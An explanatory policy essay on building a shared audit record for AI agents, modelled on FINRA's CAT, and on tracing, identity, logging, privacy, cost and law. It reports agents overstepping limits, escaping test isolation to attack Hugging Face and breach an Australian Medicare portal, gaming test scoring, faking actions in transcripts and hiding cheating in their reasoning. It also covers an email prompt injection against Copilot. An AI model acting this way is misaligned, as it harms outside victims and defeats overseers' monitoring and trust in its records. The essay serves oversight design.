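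The supplier can still explain payment 9002, because it got a confirmation, but it cannot explain payment 9001. The first request may have arrived and only the reply been lost. Or the request may never have arrived, and the buyer's accounts software, which uses the same code, may have paid the invoice independently. The account, amount and invoice number would be the same in both cases. The supplier would be at fault in the first case and the buyer in the second, so each has a reason to prefer the explanation that blames the other.

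Request numbers may not help either. Each MCP request has an ID, but the ID in the release announcement's example is 1, and many other clients could use the same number. The payment service may have better clues, such as network addresses, but somebody would have to ask for them.

The missing identifier also triggers no error. FINRA CAT would flag an unmatched handover, but tracing software treats a request without an identifier as the start of a new trace. To find such breaks, an AI record would need both companies to report the handover, even if they also passed along a trace identifier.

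*Agent-Canary-Mas* (Liu, Gai and colleagues, 2026) measured how much linked records help. The researchers built 975 pairs of tasks for groups of agents, in fields such as finance and healthcare. In one version of each task, an agent misused an ordinary feature of the protocol, for example by claiming an approval it had no right to give. The researchers then tried to identify the responsible agent and scored the results with F1, which combines how often an accusation was right with how often the culprit was found. The average score was 29.7% with the protocols' own logs and 95.5% with evidence that connected what each agent received to what it did next.

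The improvement is large, but the linked evidence included far more than a trace identifier. The researchers also planted the culprits, so they knew there was one to find. In a real dispute, several companies may each have contributed to the harm, or none may have broken a rule.

### Identifying the agent and the person behind it

The payment service in the example could identify which account to charge, but not whether the request came from an agent or the accounts software. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) argues that investigators need to know which identity an agent used for each tool call, partly so they can distinguish poor identity management from deliberate bypassing of access controls.

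*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes the same problem in longer chains, where every agent may have valid credentials but nothing connects the final action to the person who authorized the task. The paper cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the company Strata, in which only 28% of organizations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. Some of the other 72% can presumably trace them in some environments.

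An AI record would need to identify both the customer and the agent, since a person may use many agents, each of which may also serve many other people. The customer's code would be harder to create than a CCID, because an AI provider may know a customer only by an email address and a payment card. A person with accounts at two providers could easily get two codes.

For agents, *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an identifier for each instance, which is roughly one user's session with a system. In an identifier such as "lampseller4:88213", the first part is the same for every copy of the system and the second belongs to one instance. The identifier can link to safety documents, past incidents, and any instances that created this one or that this one created.

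They give an example in which identifiers may save time without making anything new possible. An agent starts several other agents, perhaps with different deployers, to make scam phone calls. If the telephone company records each caller's identifier, the police can follow the links back to the original agent and its user, but they could also try to trace network addresses. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that a network address may not reliably identify one instance.

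Users can easily avoid the links by copying text from one session into another, and the deployer may not notice the connection. Someone could also use a stolen identifier unless a digital signature ties it to the right agent. People who run models on their own computers have no deployer to issue an identifier. Because of these problems and the risks to privacy, Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments, mainly where agents make financial transactions or contact people.

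*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also calls for identifiers for individual instances, so that investigators can tell identical agents apart. But an instance may last only a few minutes, while a CCID can identify the same customer for years. To find a deployer whose agents often charge customers twice, a regulator would also need identifiers for the deployer and the system.

No single scheme has become the standard. *AIP* (2026), which proposes an identity protocol for both MCP and A2A, cites at least six Internet-Drafts from 2026 on agents' identity or authority. Internet-Drafts are working documents that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force.

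*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a way to trace an agent to an account without registering every agent. An investigator places a distinctive phrase, called a canary, in something the agent will read. The company that provides the agent then searches its records for the phrase and finds the account. In tests on real agents, simple phrases worked almost perfectly when nobody tried to remove them, and canaries based on meaning still worked when someone tried to hide them. But the agent has to be active when the investigator places the phrase, so the method might catch an agent that keeps sending spam but could not show who made payment 9001.

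### Free text and an open list of events

Software can compare two firms' CAT reports field by field, but an agent's instructions are often ordinary sentences. If the buyer asks for "40 lamps by Friday" and its agent asks the supplier for "40 lamps, soon", software can detect that the wording has changed, but it is much harder to judge automatically whether the change matters.

The text is also where many failures begin. In 2025, researchers found that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant, reveal private data. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out that the public reports left out much of what outsiders would need to explain why Copilot complied. Investigators would want the email itself, the text that passed between Copilot's parts, and any reasoning the model wrote down.

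OpenTelemetry leaves out this kind of evidence by default, so developers have to choose to record the messages and the agent's standing instructions. There are good reasons for this, since messages can contain medical details or trade secrets, but a default trace may show little beyond the fact that a model was called, how long the text was and which model replied.

Some proposals store a hash of the text instead. Kube Agentic Networking, a group that works on networks for agents, recommends hashing instructions. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) would have each organization log the agent, the model, the time, the tool and a hash of what the agent sent to the tool. A hash lets an investigator confirm that a document is the original, but somebody still has to provide the document. In the lamp example, matching hashes would make the repeated request easy to spot, unless the supplier's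 software added the time to each request, which would change the hash.

The list of AI event types is also open-ended. The CAT has about forty event types for shares, while OpenTelemetry's agent conventions name eight operations, including "chat", "invoke_agent" and "execute_tool", and let developers add their own. An "execute_tool" event could be a weather check or a transfer of $4,800. A regulator who wanted to count payments would have to know what each company called its payment tool.

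*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) finds that current traces rarely mark retries, approvals and handovers between agents as separate stages. In one example, an agent tries to send an email, fails a policy check, changes the email, and sends it after a person approves. If the log contains only the final email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the rules or found a way round them.

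They also prove that if a rule depends on information the log has no field for, nobody can use the log to decide whether the agent complied. Suppose the supplier's policy requires a person to approve any charge above $1,000. Without a field for approvals, the log would not show whether the supplier had followed that policy, however many payments it recorded accurately.

A lending example in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) shows that missing links between records can have the same effect. Four agents check an applicant's credit, income and property and then approve the loan, but each writes to its own database. The first agent estimates the applicant's debts at 32% of income, and the second agent's check puts them at about 35%. Nothing records how one figure led to the other, so the lender cannot fully show an examiner how it reached its decision.

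An AI record would probably need strict requirements for a few important actions and looser ones for the rest. Payments, messages to people, deleted files, changes to permissions and handovers between agents could each have required fields. Deployers could keep the surrounding text and supply it on request. Recording such actions need not slow agents down much. Nian and colleagues built a system that checks each action beforehand and keeps a tamper-evident record of it, with a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds.

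### The configuration record

The events in the lamp example show that the supplier's software requested payment twice, but not why its designers allowed this. To learn why, an investigator needs a configuration record, which lists the model version, instructions, tools, permissions and settings in force when an AI system acted. After Knight Capital's failure, such a record for each server could have shown immediately that one of them was running old code.

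Much of the list below follows Ezell and colleagues, who set out what developers and deployers should keep for investigators. The examples are invented.

| Field | Supplier's agent at 10:00 | What it could explain |
|---|---|---|
| Provider and exact model version | P2, version of 3 November | A change in behaviour after an update |
| Agent version | 4.2 | A fault that only some customers met |
| Standing instructions | "Charge the invoice once the order is confirmed" | Why the agent asked for payment |
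| Tools and their versions | Payment tool 2.3 | A missing check for repeated requests |
| Permissions and credentials | May charge up to $10,000 | Why the payment service accepted the request |
| Approval rules and filters | No human approval below $10,000 | Why nobody stopped the second charge |
| Connecting code | Resends a request if the connection breaks | The second charge itself |
| Memory and data sources | Customer file from 9 a.m. | Decisions based on old information |
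| Model settings | Temperature 0.7, no seed | Different answers to the same request |
| Time in force and who made the change | Since 4 November, supplier's engineer | Which other tasks had the same fault |

The "connecting code" row most directly explains the double payment. "Time in force" makes the record useful beyond a single dispute, because the supplier can search for every payment since 4 November that followed a broken connection.

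OpenTelemetry already has fields for several of these items, including the agent's version, its instructions and the model's settings. To avoid repeating everything with each event, a deployer could file a configuration once, give it an identifier, and put that identifier on every event until the configuration changed. If an engineer changed a permission at 10:05, later events would carry a new identifier.

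No single company could fill in the whole table, so a configuration record would need contributions from several, just as an order's history does. The supplier knows its agent's permissions, but P2 knows which version of the model it ran. The buyer may know neither, since A2A doesn't require the supplier to reveal them.

### Changed models and unrepeatable answers

A provider can change a model without changing the name deployers use for it. OpenTelemetry partly deals with this by recording both the name a deployer requested, such as "gpt-4", and the name of the model that generated the response, such as "gpt-4-0613". But the second name may stay the same when the provider changes its filters or standing instructions.

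Such changes can greatly affect how a system behaves. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 25 April 2025, the model became overly flattering. The following month, somebody changed the standing instructions for xAI's chatbot, Grok, and it began to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers log the changes in each version, including changes to training data, training methods and other parts of the system. Even a complete log may not quickly show what caused a problem, because changes can interact. OpenAI wrote that several changes to GPT-4o had looked beneficial individually but may have caused the problem in combination.

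The record has to include the model's actual replies, because an investigator looking for the cause can't count on reproducing them by running the agent again with the same inputs. Models often choose words partly at random. The temperature setting controls how much their answers vary, and a seed fixes the starting point for the random choices. But OpenTelemetry describes using the same seed as making the same result only "more likely".

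Reruns are still useful if there are enough of them. Suppose the supplier suspects that P2's update of 3 November made its agent more likely to make mistakes with invoices. The supplier could run the lamp order 1,000 times with each version in a simulated payment service. If the agent asked for a second charge 80 times with the new version and twice with the old one, the update would be a likely cause of the increase, though not necessarily of the second charge in this case. The test would require P2 to keep the old version and let investigators use it. Ezell and colleagues propose secure access programs for serious incidents, including visits to the developer's premises.

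Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, which can be valuable evidence, much as a trader's emails are. In one of OpenAI's tests, an agent's written reasoning showed that it planned to cheat by skipping checks on its code. But Ezell and colleagues warn that this reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action. Training can make this worse, since models penalised for writing about cheating may learn to cheat without writing about it.

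In the lamp example, the second charge would not appear in the model's reasoning, because the connecting code sent it without calling the model again. If P2's model had instead requested both charges and written "the first payment failed" before the second, the supplier would know what the model wrote, but not whether that belief led to the charge. The supplier could test this by rerunning the task many times, adding only a message that confirms the first payment. If the agent still often requested a second charge, the lost confirmation would probably not be the main cause.

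## What an AI record would miss, expose and cost

In the lamp example, every company involved kept records and could share them. A real AI record would also have to handle agents that no outside company can see, conversations people expect to stay private, and traffic growing far faster than trading.

### Activity that nobody would report

Anyone who wants to trade listed shares normally has to use a broker, so the SEC can reach almost every order by regulating brokers and exchanges. AI has no equivalent intermediary. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on a private computer without making calls that a provider could report. A foreign provider sees its customers' calls but may have no duty to report them to an American database. AI companies also run huge numbers of agents internally for training and testing, with no customer involved.

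Critics could therefore argue that the record would burden companies that follow the rules and miss people with something to hide. It might also drive honest users away. According to *Security incident disclosure* (2026) by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, it first sent attack logs to commercial models while investigating a break-in in July 2026. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. If every call to a commercial model went into a central database, other firms would have a similar reason to run models privately.

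Supporters can reply that an agent on a private computer usually has to reach somebody else's system to do harm, and that the system's owner can report what arrived. But that report would give investigators only the receiving side of each handover. An unmatched report in the CAT usually means that a firm made a mistake, whereas unmatched reports in an AI record could be so common that nobody would investigate most of them.

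The better reply is that large AI companies' own agents have caused serious incidents, and those companies are easy to find and regulate. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, has documented dozens of cases of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A record limited to customers' calls would have missed two incidents in 2026 that involved OpenAI's internal agents.

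### The break-in at Hugging Face

The first was the break-in that Hugging Face was investigating. OpenAI had been using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It meant to keep the agents offline and isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring software worked. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

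Several organizations each held part of the evidence:

| Organization | What it had | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The agents' transcripts and messages, and its own server logs | A full view of the damage at Hugging Face |
| Hugging Face | Its own platform logs, and agent logs recovered from a rented machine | The name of the company behind the agents |
| A customer of Modal, a cloud company | The rented machine, which the agents used as a base | Probably the agents' origin |
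| "Organization 1", which OpenAI does not name | An account where the agents stored files | Probably the purpose of the files |

Hugging Face cut off the agents on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. It had more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know which model was responsible. The day after the announcement, OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, contacted the company to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

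OpenAI's technical report describes how the companies made the connection. On 19 July a security tool alerted OpenAI's staff to unusual activity on the company's own network. While investigating, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face about them on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in. Hugging Face's evidence also contained the name of an OpenAI server and the same Organization 1 account. OpenAI (2026) made the connection public on 21 July, and a week later reported that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident.

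The credentials, the server name and the account served as a trace identifier only by luck. A real trace identifier would probably not have helped, because an agent breaking into a system has no reason to pass one along.

A central record of what the agents wrote and did might have led to the match several days sooner. If OpenAI had been required to file its agents' activity by the next morning, including at weekends, an investigator searching the filings for Hugging Face's name on 14 July would probably have found it in the records of hundreds of agents. That would have been too late to prevent the break-in, but it would have given OpenAI a reason to stop the test before 19 July, when agents took control of more of OpenAI's own network.

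OpenAI already had warnings that it failed to act on. In late May an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On 27 June an alert led staff to a similar test, but the people on call said they did not need to stop it. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken control of an internal server. They shut it down, and testing resumed two days later. The managers handling incidents did not yet understand what the agents' messages meant. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. Sending the same evidence to an outside database would have helped only if somebody there had understood it better.

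### How good the evidence was

METR's investigators got about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and ran the searches that selected the transcripts. It was generous with access and invited the investigators back twice after they pointed out gaps, but they had only about 285 transcripts on their first two visits. With a shared record, they could have run their own searches from the start.

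The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times, and no times for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not reconstruct them within its limits on time and computing. The investigators estimated the times themselves and tested their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. A rule like the CAT's, which requires a time on every event, would have made this work unnecessary.

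Other problems would be harder to fix with rules. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity. In at least 96 of them, or about 7%, the agent had also faked actions, so the transcript showed one command while the agent ran another. The faking METR found was limited to small, obvious tests, but METR could not rule out subtler cases. Sending transcripts to a central database would not correct false entries. A second company's log could expose them, as Hugging Face's logs could for actions that reached its servers. But many of an agent's actions never leave its own computer, so no second log of them exists.

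A central copy would, however, protect records from later changes. OpenAI copied the messages on 20 July, after agents had gained enough control of its network to delete or edit them. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents did so. If OpenAI had sent each day's messages elsewhere the next morning, investigators could have compared the two copies.

### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

The second incident took much longer to come to light. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It took public and non-public files, but OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, released by the government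 in November, to reconstruct what followed.

The table compares the two incidents:

| Step | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 11–13 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI connects it to its agents | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI tells the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| The victim sees the message | 20 July | 11 September |
| News reaches the public | 16 July | By 24 September |

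OpenAI found the Medicare breach up to 54 days after it happened, while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It took another 29 days to tell Services Australia, which runs the portal. OpenAI sent its email to an inbox where the public reports security problems, and agency staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

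Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's response. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the late disclosure. Hollingworth also reports that the incident might have affected three other government systems.

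A shared record could have shortened the first delay, but only if somebody had searched it for the right thing. An investigator could have listed every time an internal agent contacted an Australian government website, using only metadata such as the time and destination. But the portal was open to the public, and most visits were presumably innocent. To tell a break-in from a normal visit, the investigator would need to see what the agent sent and received.

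The later delays had more to do with communication than evidence. OpenAI knew about the breach for four weeks before it told the agency, and the agency's internal reporting was slow. A rule requiring prompt notification would have addressed both delays more directly than a database.

Services Australia seems to have learned of the breach only from OpenAI's email, so it had to rely at first on OpenAI's account of what the agent had taken. An investigator with both OpenAI's records and the portal's own logs could have checked that account. But a US record would be unlikely to include an Australian government website, just as the CAT leaves out an order's history at a foreign broker.

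### What the text would reveal

An AI record that holds the full text of requests and replies would expose far more about people than the CAT does. People ask chatbots about illnesses, divorces and trouble with the police. Companies give them unpublished designs, contracts and source code.

Removing names would not reliably make this text anonymous. Suppose a user asks about the side effects of an epilepsy drug, then about a dispute with a landlord in a small town, and later about the timetable of the village school where she teaches. She never gives her name, but if a customer code like the CCID links the conversations, a neighbour could probably work out who she is and then read about her epilepsy. Anonymity would also do little to protect a trade secret, because a rival who reads an unpublished chip design learns the secret even without knowing whose it is.

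Agents' records are also dangerous to collect because they often contain working passwords and access codes. In July, the agents' messages included credentials for Hugging Face's systems. A central database that copied such messages within a day could hold credentials before their owners noticed the theft and replaced them. It would also copy stolen information. If OpenAI had filed the full transcript of the Medicare breach, the Australian government's non-public files might have ended up in an American database.

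### The order to keep ChatGPT conversations

A court tested part of this idea in 2025, though for a different purpose. The New York Times had sued OpenAI in late 2023 for allegedly training its models on the newspaper's articles without permission or payment. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to keep conversations it would otherwise have deleted. She wanted to know whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of copyright infringement, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025).

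The order covered a great deal of traffic but had large exceptions, which OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) sets out:

| Customers | Covered by the order? | Usual practice |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team | Yes | OpenAI removes deleted chats within 30 days |
| Most businesses that connect their own software to OpenAI's models | Yes | OpenAI removes requests and replies from its logs after 30 days |
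| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | No | The customer decides how long to keep chats |
| Businesses with a "zero data retention" agreement | No | OpenAI never logs requests or replies |

The court order also covered temporary chats, which users expected to disappear, as Willison pointed out at the time in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*.

OpenAI called the order "vastly overbroad" and said that keeping everything indefinitely broke its promises to users and industry norms. It asked Wang to reconsider and appealed to a district judge. As the defendant, OpenAI had an interest in limiting what the newspaper could search, but the order did conflict with its promises, and people had deleted conversations believing they would soon be gone.

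OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months, under an agreement between the parties that Wang approved on 9 October. OpenAI still had to keep what it had saved by then, except conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep preserving replies to accounts the parties had agreed on. In late October it said a small legal and security team was holding the saved data and would not give it to the newspaper "at this time". In November Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a separate sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld this in January 2026.

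The episode weakens the argument that AI companies cannot keep this much text. OpenAI kept it at short notice, although it did not have to put the text in a common format, link it to anyone else's records or send it to a central database.

The exceptions are a bigger problem for a shared record. Large companies with Enterprise accounts or zero-retention agreements are likely to run many of the agents that investigators would care about most. A full-text record would have to override those agreements or leave the companies out. The European exception suggests that a worldwide record would also conflict with foreign privacy law. People in lawsuits unrelated to AI safety would probably ask for a central record, as they did for the sample of 20 million conversations.

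### Keeping the text with the companies

Designers could avoid much of this exposure by leaving the full text with the companies and putting only metadata or hashes in the shared record. An investigator would find the relevant events in the shared record and then ask the company for the text. The SEC has done something similar with customers' names.

A shared record that relied on companies' copies would work only if the company still had the text. The usual 30-day limit would often be too short. If the agent that broke into the Medicare portal on 19 June had been a business customer's instead of OpenAI's own, OpenAI might have deleted the agent's requests by 19 July, more than three weeks before its review found the breach. Companies would therefore need to keep the text longer, perhaps for six months or a year. Users would lose some of the privacy that OpenAI defended in court, but nobody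 would gather all their conversations in one place.

Hashes protect long documents well, but an attacker can guess short messages such as "approve" or "$4,800", just as they can guess Social Security numbers. A secret key would prevent this. But if each company used its own key, the same message would produce different hashes at different companies, and the central record couldn't match them. If all the companies shared one key, anyone who stole it could guess the messages.

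Hashes would also have been of limited use in July. OpenAI and Hugging Face each had copies of the same stolen credentials, so they could have connected their investigations by comparing hashes of the credentials, without revealing a password. But the credentials were inside longer messages, and the hash of a whole message cannot be used to match one part of it. Software would have had to recognise each credential and hash it separately.

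### An estimate of the volume

AI companies rarely publish how many calls their models handle, but Google publishes how many tokens it processes. A token is a short piece of text, on average about three quarters of an English word. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that businesses and developers were sending nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, or about 46 trillion a day, through Google's model interfaces in October 2026.

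The rest of the estimate depends on these assumptions:

| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Google's share of all such traffic | One fifth | A guess, since no published total exists |
| Tokens in a model call, including the reply | 10,000 | A guess; agents often resend long histories |
| Reports for each call | 4 | Provider and deployer report the call; deployer and tool host report one action that follows |
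| Full text | 4 bytes per token | Typical for English |
| Metadata | 500 bytes per report | Names, times, versions and settings |
| Digest | 100 bytes per report | A hash, a time and a few identifiers |
| Storage | $20 per terabyte a month | Close to ordinary cloud prices |

On these assumptions, Google's interfaces handle 4.6 billion calls a day and the whole industry handles 23 billion. With four reports for each call, the record would receive 92 billion reports a day, or about 34 trillion a year. The CAT took in 154 trillion events in 2024, so the AI record would receive a little over a fifth as many.

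The estimate depends most on the number of tokens per call. The yearly total rises to 168 trillion calls if the average call uses 2,000 tokens, and falls to about 7 trillion if it uses 50,000. The estimate also leaves out Google's own products. In late 2025, Google processed 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month across all its products and interfaces, more than four times the traffic through its interfaces alone. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* argues that such totals mostly reflect computing effort rather than real use. A model that reasons at length uses more tokens to answer the same question, so the number of tokens can grow much faster than the number of calls.

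The three kinds of record differ greatly in size:

| | Full text | Metadata only | Digests only |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data each day | 922 terabytes | 46 terabytes | 9 terabytes |
| New data each year | 336,000 terabytes | 17,000 terabytes | 3,400 terabytes |
| Cost of storing one year's data for a year | $81 million | $4 million | $0.8 million |

Storing even the full text looks affordable by these figures, and the amount to store could be much smaller because an agent normally resends the whole conversation each time it calls the model. If an agent makes 50 calls and each adds 1,000 tokens, the model processes 1,275,000 tokens, but only 50,000 of them are new. A record that stored each piece of text once would need about 4% of the space.

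Storage is only part of the cost. FINRA CAT also checks and links the reports it receives, and handling a million events cost roughly $1 in 2024. At that rate, a metadata record with 34 trillion reports would cost about $34 million a year. AI reports are less uniform than stock orders, so linking them would probably cost more. The figure also excludes what companies would spend preparing their reports. Brokers say this preparation accounts for most of the cost of the CAT.

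### The cost of reading the record

Analysing full text costs much more than storing it. METR's investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing on their analysis, or around $300 per transcript. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had to rely on AI agents to read them. The agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, but they also made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, including missing a large amount of data in an early draft of a chart.

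Suppose a regulator had a cheap model read every transcript once, at ten cents per million tokens. Reading the industry's 230 trillion tokens a day would cost $23 million a day, or about $8.4 billion a year, which is more than fifty times the CAT's initial budget for 2026. Reading one transcript in a thousand would cost about $8.4 million a year, but would probably have missed the Medicare breach, which was one run among billions.

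Investigators who already have a suspicion do not need to read everything in a full-text record, as its supporters can point out. They can use metadata to narrow the search, then read a few hundred transcripts closely. In July, Hugging Face knew when the attack had happened and which systems it had affected, so a search could have started there. But in June nobody was looking for a break-in at an Australian statistics portal, and it is hard to say which search would have found it.

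### Agents that talk to other agents

Today's volume may also be a poor guide to next year's. The *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) of Alphabet, Google's parent company, reports 7 billion tokens a minute through direct use of its model interfaces. Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) puts the figure at about 22 billion, and by October 2026 it was nearly 32 billion, more than four and a half times the level a year earlier. If reports grew at the same rate, the estimated 34 trillion a year would reach the CAT's 2024 total of about 154 trillion by October 2027. Options quotes took about eight years to grow 28-fold, while AI traffic would take a little over two years at the recent rate.

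Agents could cause this growth much as options market makers did, by sending many messages for every transaction. Suppose the buyer's agent asks 50 suppliers' agents for the price of 40 lamps. Each supplier's agent then asks four others about stock, delivery, credit and discounts. That makes 250 requests, or 500 reports if both sides report each request. If the buyer's agent checks prices every hour for a day, it produces 12,000 reports before buying anything. The CAT receives about 3,000 quotes from market makers for each options contract traded.

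A market maker's software can produce a quote for almost nothing, whereas an AI agent usually has to call a model before it sends a message, and somebody pays for that call. This cost should discourage some pointless messages, but less so as models get cheaper. Routine price requests can also avoid the cost, because simple software can handle them without a model.

The July incident suggests how quickly agents can fill a record. METR counted 70,000 messages and files, which took up about 1.2 million entries on OpenAI's server because the agents broke large files into pieces. The same part of the server held about 20 million entries in all, most of them apparently connected with attempts to cheat on tests. A shared record could have received between 70,000 and 20 million reports from the same activity, depending on what counted as an event.

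Most of that activity also failed. Hugging Face's technical timeline covers about 17,600 of the agents' actions, and the company's staff had to find the few that succeeded among thousands that failed. FINRA CAT may delete options market makers' quotes after a year, but deleting agents' messages that soon would be riskier. About 60% of the messages on 11 July concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and those were the best evidence of how hundreds of agents had coordinated it.

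Combining repeated requests would be a safer way to save space. The buyer's 24 hourly price checks could become one report with a count of 24, which would cut the day's reports from 12,000 to 500. But the record would have to list every repeated payment request separately, with its own time, because in the lamp example a repeated request made the buyer pay twice.

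## Who could require and keep an AI record

The SEC could order the CAT without anyone's agreement. Brokers must register with the SEC, keep whatever records it prescribes, and show them to its examiners. Nearly all brokers must also join an SRO. American law gives no regulator comparable powers over AI companies.

An AI record could probably do without SROs. They provided the CAT with technical staff, money and a way to bind brokers, but under the SEC's November 2026 proposal, firms would report directly to the SEC. Registration is harder to replace because it gives a regulator a list of the companies that should be reporting, so the regulator can tell when one sends nothing. A regulator investigating a single incident doesn't need the list, because it can start with the companies involved.

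The power over records is essential because without it, each company decides which logs to keep and who may see them. For example, METR could investigate the Hugging Face break-in only because OpenAI agreed.

New York and Illinois require the largest AI companies to register from January 2027. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the cost of running the law. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, according to the New York State Senate's *A. 9449*, the final text of the RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, also known as SB 315. In New York, the duty applies to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

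In the lamp example, the model providers P1 and P2 might have to register, but the buyer, the supplier and the payment service would not, even though the supplier's software sent the second charge. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than a tenth of one percent of the revenue that makes a developer "large".

### Logging duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring the necessary logs. Under Article 12, a high-risk AI system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. High-risk systems include those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, and AI in some regulated products.

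Article 19 requires providers of these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Article 21 requires providers to give authorities access to those logs on a reasoned request. Both articles are in the marked-up text of the Act that the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) published after the July amendments. Deployers have the same six-month duty under Article 26(6), according to Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024). None of these duties applies yet. Logging becomes compulsory on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

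Article 12 lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a police list. Those logs must include when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who checked the result. Logs for other systems must cover events that help identify risks or major changes and monitor how the system works.

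These articles do not set a common format or require companies to share identifiers or link their records. International standards bodies have been drafting a standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, which could supply some of what is missing.

A European lender whose four loan agents each wrote to a separate database, as in the earlier example, would have to keep those logs for six months, but no article expressly requires the lender to make them joinable. A regulator might object that logs that can't be joined fall short of the "traceability" Article 12 calls for. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* makes the related argument that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are insufficient, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak human oversight.

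The supplier's agent in the lamp example probably would not count as high-risk, so these articles would not require anyone to log the two payments.

### Incident reports and audits in three states

The American state laws mostly require companies to report incidents, not to record events as they happen. Illinois became the third state with such a law, after California and New York, when its governor signed it on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The table compares the three laws with the EU's AI Act, using the Act's incident-reporting deadlines as given in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026).

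| Law | Main duties | Deadline for incident reports | Must companies log AI activity? | Common format or links between firms? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Logs for high-risk systems, incident reports | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Yes, for high-risk systems | No |
| California SB 53 | Published safety framework, incident reports | 15 days | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California, plus a disclosure statement | 72 hours | No | No |
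| Illinois SB 315 | As in New York, plus yearly audits from 2028 | 72 hours | No | No |

All three states also require notice within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reports can be very brief. The form in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) includes the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model.

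Few incidents would meet California's definition. It covers death or injury from a loss of control or from tampering with a model's weights, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The double payment plainly would not qualify, and the breach of the Australian Medicare portal probably would not either.

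California requires developers to keep some material for five years, but only the unredacted versions of documents they publish. An investigator could therefore find out what safety measures a company had promised, even if the company had long since deleted the record of what its agent did.

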